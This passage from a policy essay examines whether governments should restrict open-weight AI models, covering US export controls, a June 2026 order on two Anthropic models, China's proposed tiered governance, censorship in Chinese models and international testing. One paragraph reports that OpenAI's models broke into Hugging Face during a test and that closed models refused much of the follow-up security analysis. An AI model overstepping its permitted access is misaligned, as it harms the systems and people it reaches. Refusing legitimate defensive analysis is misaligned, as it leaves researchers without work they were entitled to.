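None of the report's five main findings mentions propaganda or censorship. A bill that advanced in Congress in September comes closer, because it would publicise the risks of Chinese models and promote American ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In December, a software trade group asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

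US export controls have not restricted the release of open weights. In January 2025 the government issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The next administration rescinded the rule two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the US government has no legal tool for controlling published weights.

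On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against a closed developer, telling Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the reversal partly to the fact that comparable models remained available elsewhere.

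The episode also supports the case for open release. A newspaper using Fable 5 to search leaked documents would have lost access overnight on a government's order, whereas nobody could have cut off a model running on the newspaper's own computers.

Khawam thinks export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Before publication, a government can deal with a single developer, but afterwards it has to deal with everyone who has a copy. Requiring a licence to publish would also be poorly suited to preventing deception. According to another Just Security article, export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about domestic misuse. For example, a propagandist in Ohio who wants to influence a vote there is not importing or exporting anything.

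### What Beijing might withhold

China's government could do more than America's to change what people can download, because most of the leading open developers are Chinese. Cheung and Wang describe growing support in China for "tiered governance". Under a proposal by the legal scholar Chen Bing, developers would register basic models and publish them freely. More advanced models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and developers would generally not publish models that bear on national security. China's commerce ministry has met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

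None of this was law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. In July, Uren suspected that the "golden age" of capable open models was ending, but Z.AI published GLM-5.3 in August and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

Beijing has reasons to keep some models open. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has told investors that China has only 5% as much computing power as the United States, and publishing weights lets developers around the world help improve Chinese models. Publishing them may also spread Chinese technical standards and governance norms, which Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries will "naturally accept" when they accept the models.

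A tiered system might therefore withhold the most capable agents while Chinese companies kept publishing smaller models with the government's positions in their weights. Huang Li, another Chinese scholar, has proposed barring the publication of models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems, but Huang's examples do not include deceiving foreign voters.

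A national rule could still achieve something that individual restraint cannot. Suppose that five developers can each build an equally capable agent, and that each has an 80% chance of deciding, independently, not to publish it. The chance that all five hold back is only

0.8⁵ ≈ 33%

So there is a two in three chance that somebody publishes, even though every developer is fairly cautious. If three of the five are in China and the Chinese government forbids them from publishing, the chance that the agent stays private rises to 64%. If the US government does the same for the other two, it becomes much harder to get the agent without stealing it. A rule in one country therefore makes a rule in the other more useful, although each government can cite the other's inaction as a reason to do nothing.

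### Hidden use and time to prepare

A ban could also make Chinese models harder to track. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing because they run the models on servers in the United States, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use them. The maker of a homework assistant now has no strong reason to hide that it is built on Qwen. If using Qwen became illegal, a maker who kept using it would have to hide this, and a historian who noticed a slanted answer would find it harder to trace its source. Tech Policy Press published a similar warning that broad export controls may make it harder to see where models go.

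Supporters of restraint can reply that even a short delay gives people time to prepare. AISI makes this argument about hacking, saying that organisations with access to the best closed models can find and repair weaknesses before open models catch up. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has already urged organisations to improve their defences.

It is less clear who would use the time to prepare for deception, or how. In a few months, social networks could study how a new agent behaves when it runs fake accounts, and researchers could repeat an eight-week experiment like the one by Velez and colleagues. Rebuilding a local newspaper would take longer. A town council could use the time to decide how to check whether letters come from residents, but it would need a warning, and probably more specific advice than to expect more fake letters.

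Anyone who wants a developer to withhold a model to protect public debate should have to identify something it can do that no published model can, give evidence that an equally capable model won't be published for months, and name the people who will use the delay. To show that withholding is pointless, critics should have to name a published model that is equally good at the same task. A general benchmark score is not enough, since persuasiveness depends so much on later training. If critics argue that a ban would lead people to use models secretly, they also need evidence of that, such as traces of banned models in products whose makers deny using them.

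### Whether barring foreign models would protect public knowledge

There is a reasonable case for a ban. Some Chinese models repeat government positions after people download them, and few developers adopt corrected versions. CNAS argues that widespread adoption embeds the Communist Party's ideology in foreign systems even if Beijing takes no further action. A ban would make it harder for slanted models to reach American schools through products whose makers never tested them.

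But a ban would also stop uses where the slant hardly matters, such as Airbnb's use of Qwen to summarise customer complaints. It might cover R1 1776, because Perplexity built it from a Chinese model, and it could prevent American researchers from examining the weights in which they found the censorship. Activists and journalists who need a private assistant would lose many of the strongest ones, as would people whose work closed models refuse to help with. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, American closed models refused to do much of the analysis of the attack, and Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2 instead. A researcher who studies terrorist propaganda could easily have the same problem.

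A relevant American precedent dates from 1965, when the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. Models differ from printed material, and a court might accept a ban that the government justified by the risk of espionage or sabotage. It would probably be more sceptical if the aim were to protect Americans from a foreign government's opinions.

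A narrower rule could protect readers better. The duties to name the original model and report what it refuses could extend to companies whose products answer questions about news, history or politics. They should apply whatever country the model comes from, as MacCarthy proposes for safety tests. If the government publicised only the faults of Chinese models, a school that switched to an American model might wrongly assume it had no faults.

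### What governments have agreed

China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Its main offer to poorer countries is access to models, which may give their citizens more choice but does not settle when a developer should hold a model back. APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies that includes China and the United States, also issued a statement that month, but APEC's commitments do not bind its members.

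Allies have gone further in practical cooperation. The British and American institutes published the results of their joint tests of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. The tests covered only hacking, and neither institute had the power to stop the release.

Agreement on deception would be harder. Chinese rules already treat content that harms the nation's image as a danger, so a Chinese tester might fail a model for describing the Tiananmen killings accurately. Governments could start by running the same persuasion test on new models and publishing the results, without promising to withhold any model. Developers would then know whether a new model could do something that no published model could. But the governments would probably have to leave out subjects such as Taiwan, because they would not agree on which claims were false.
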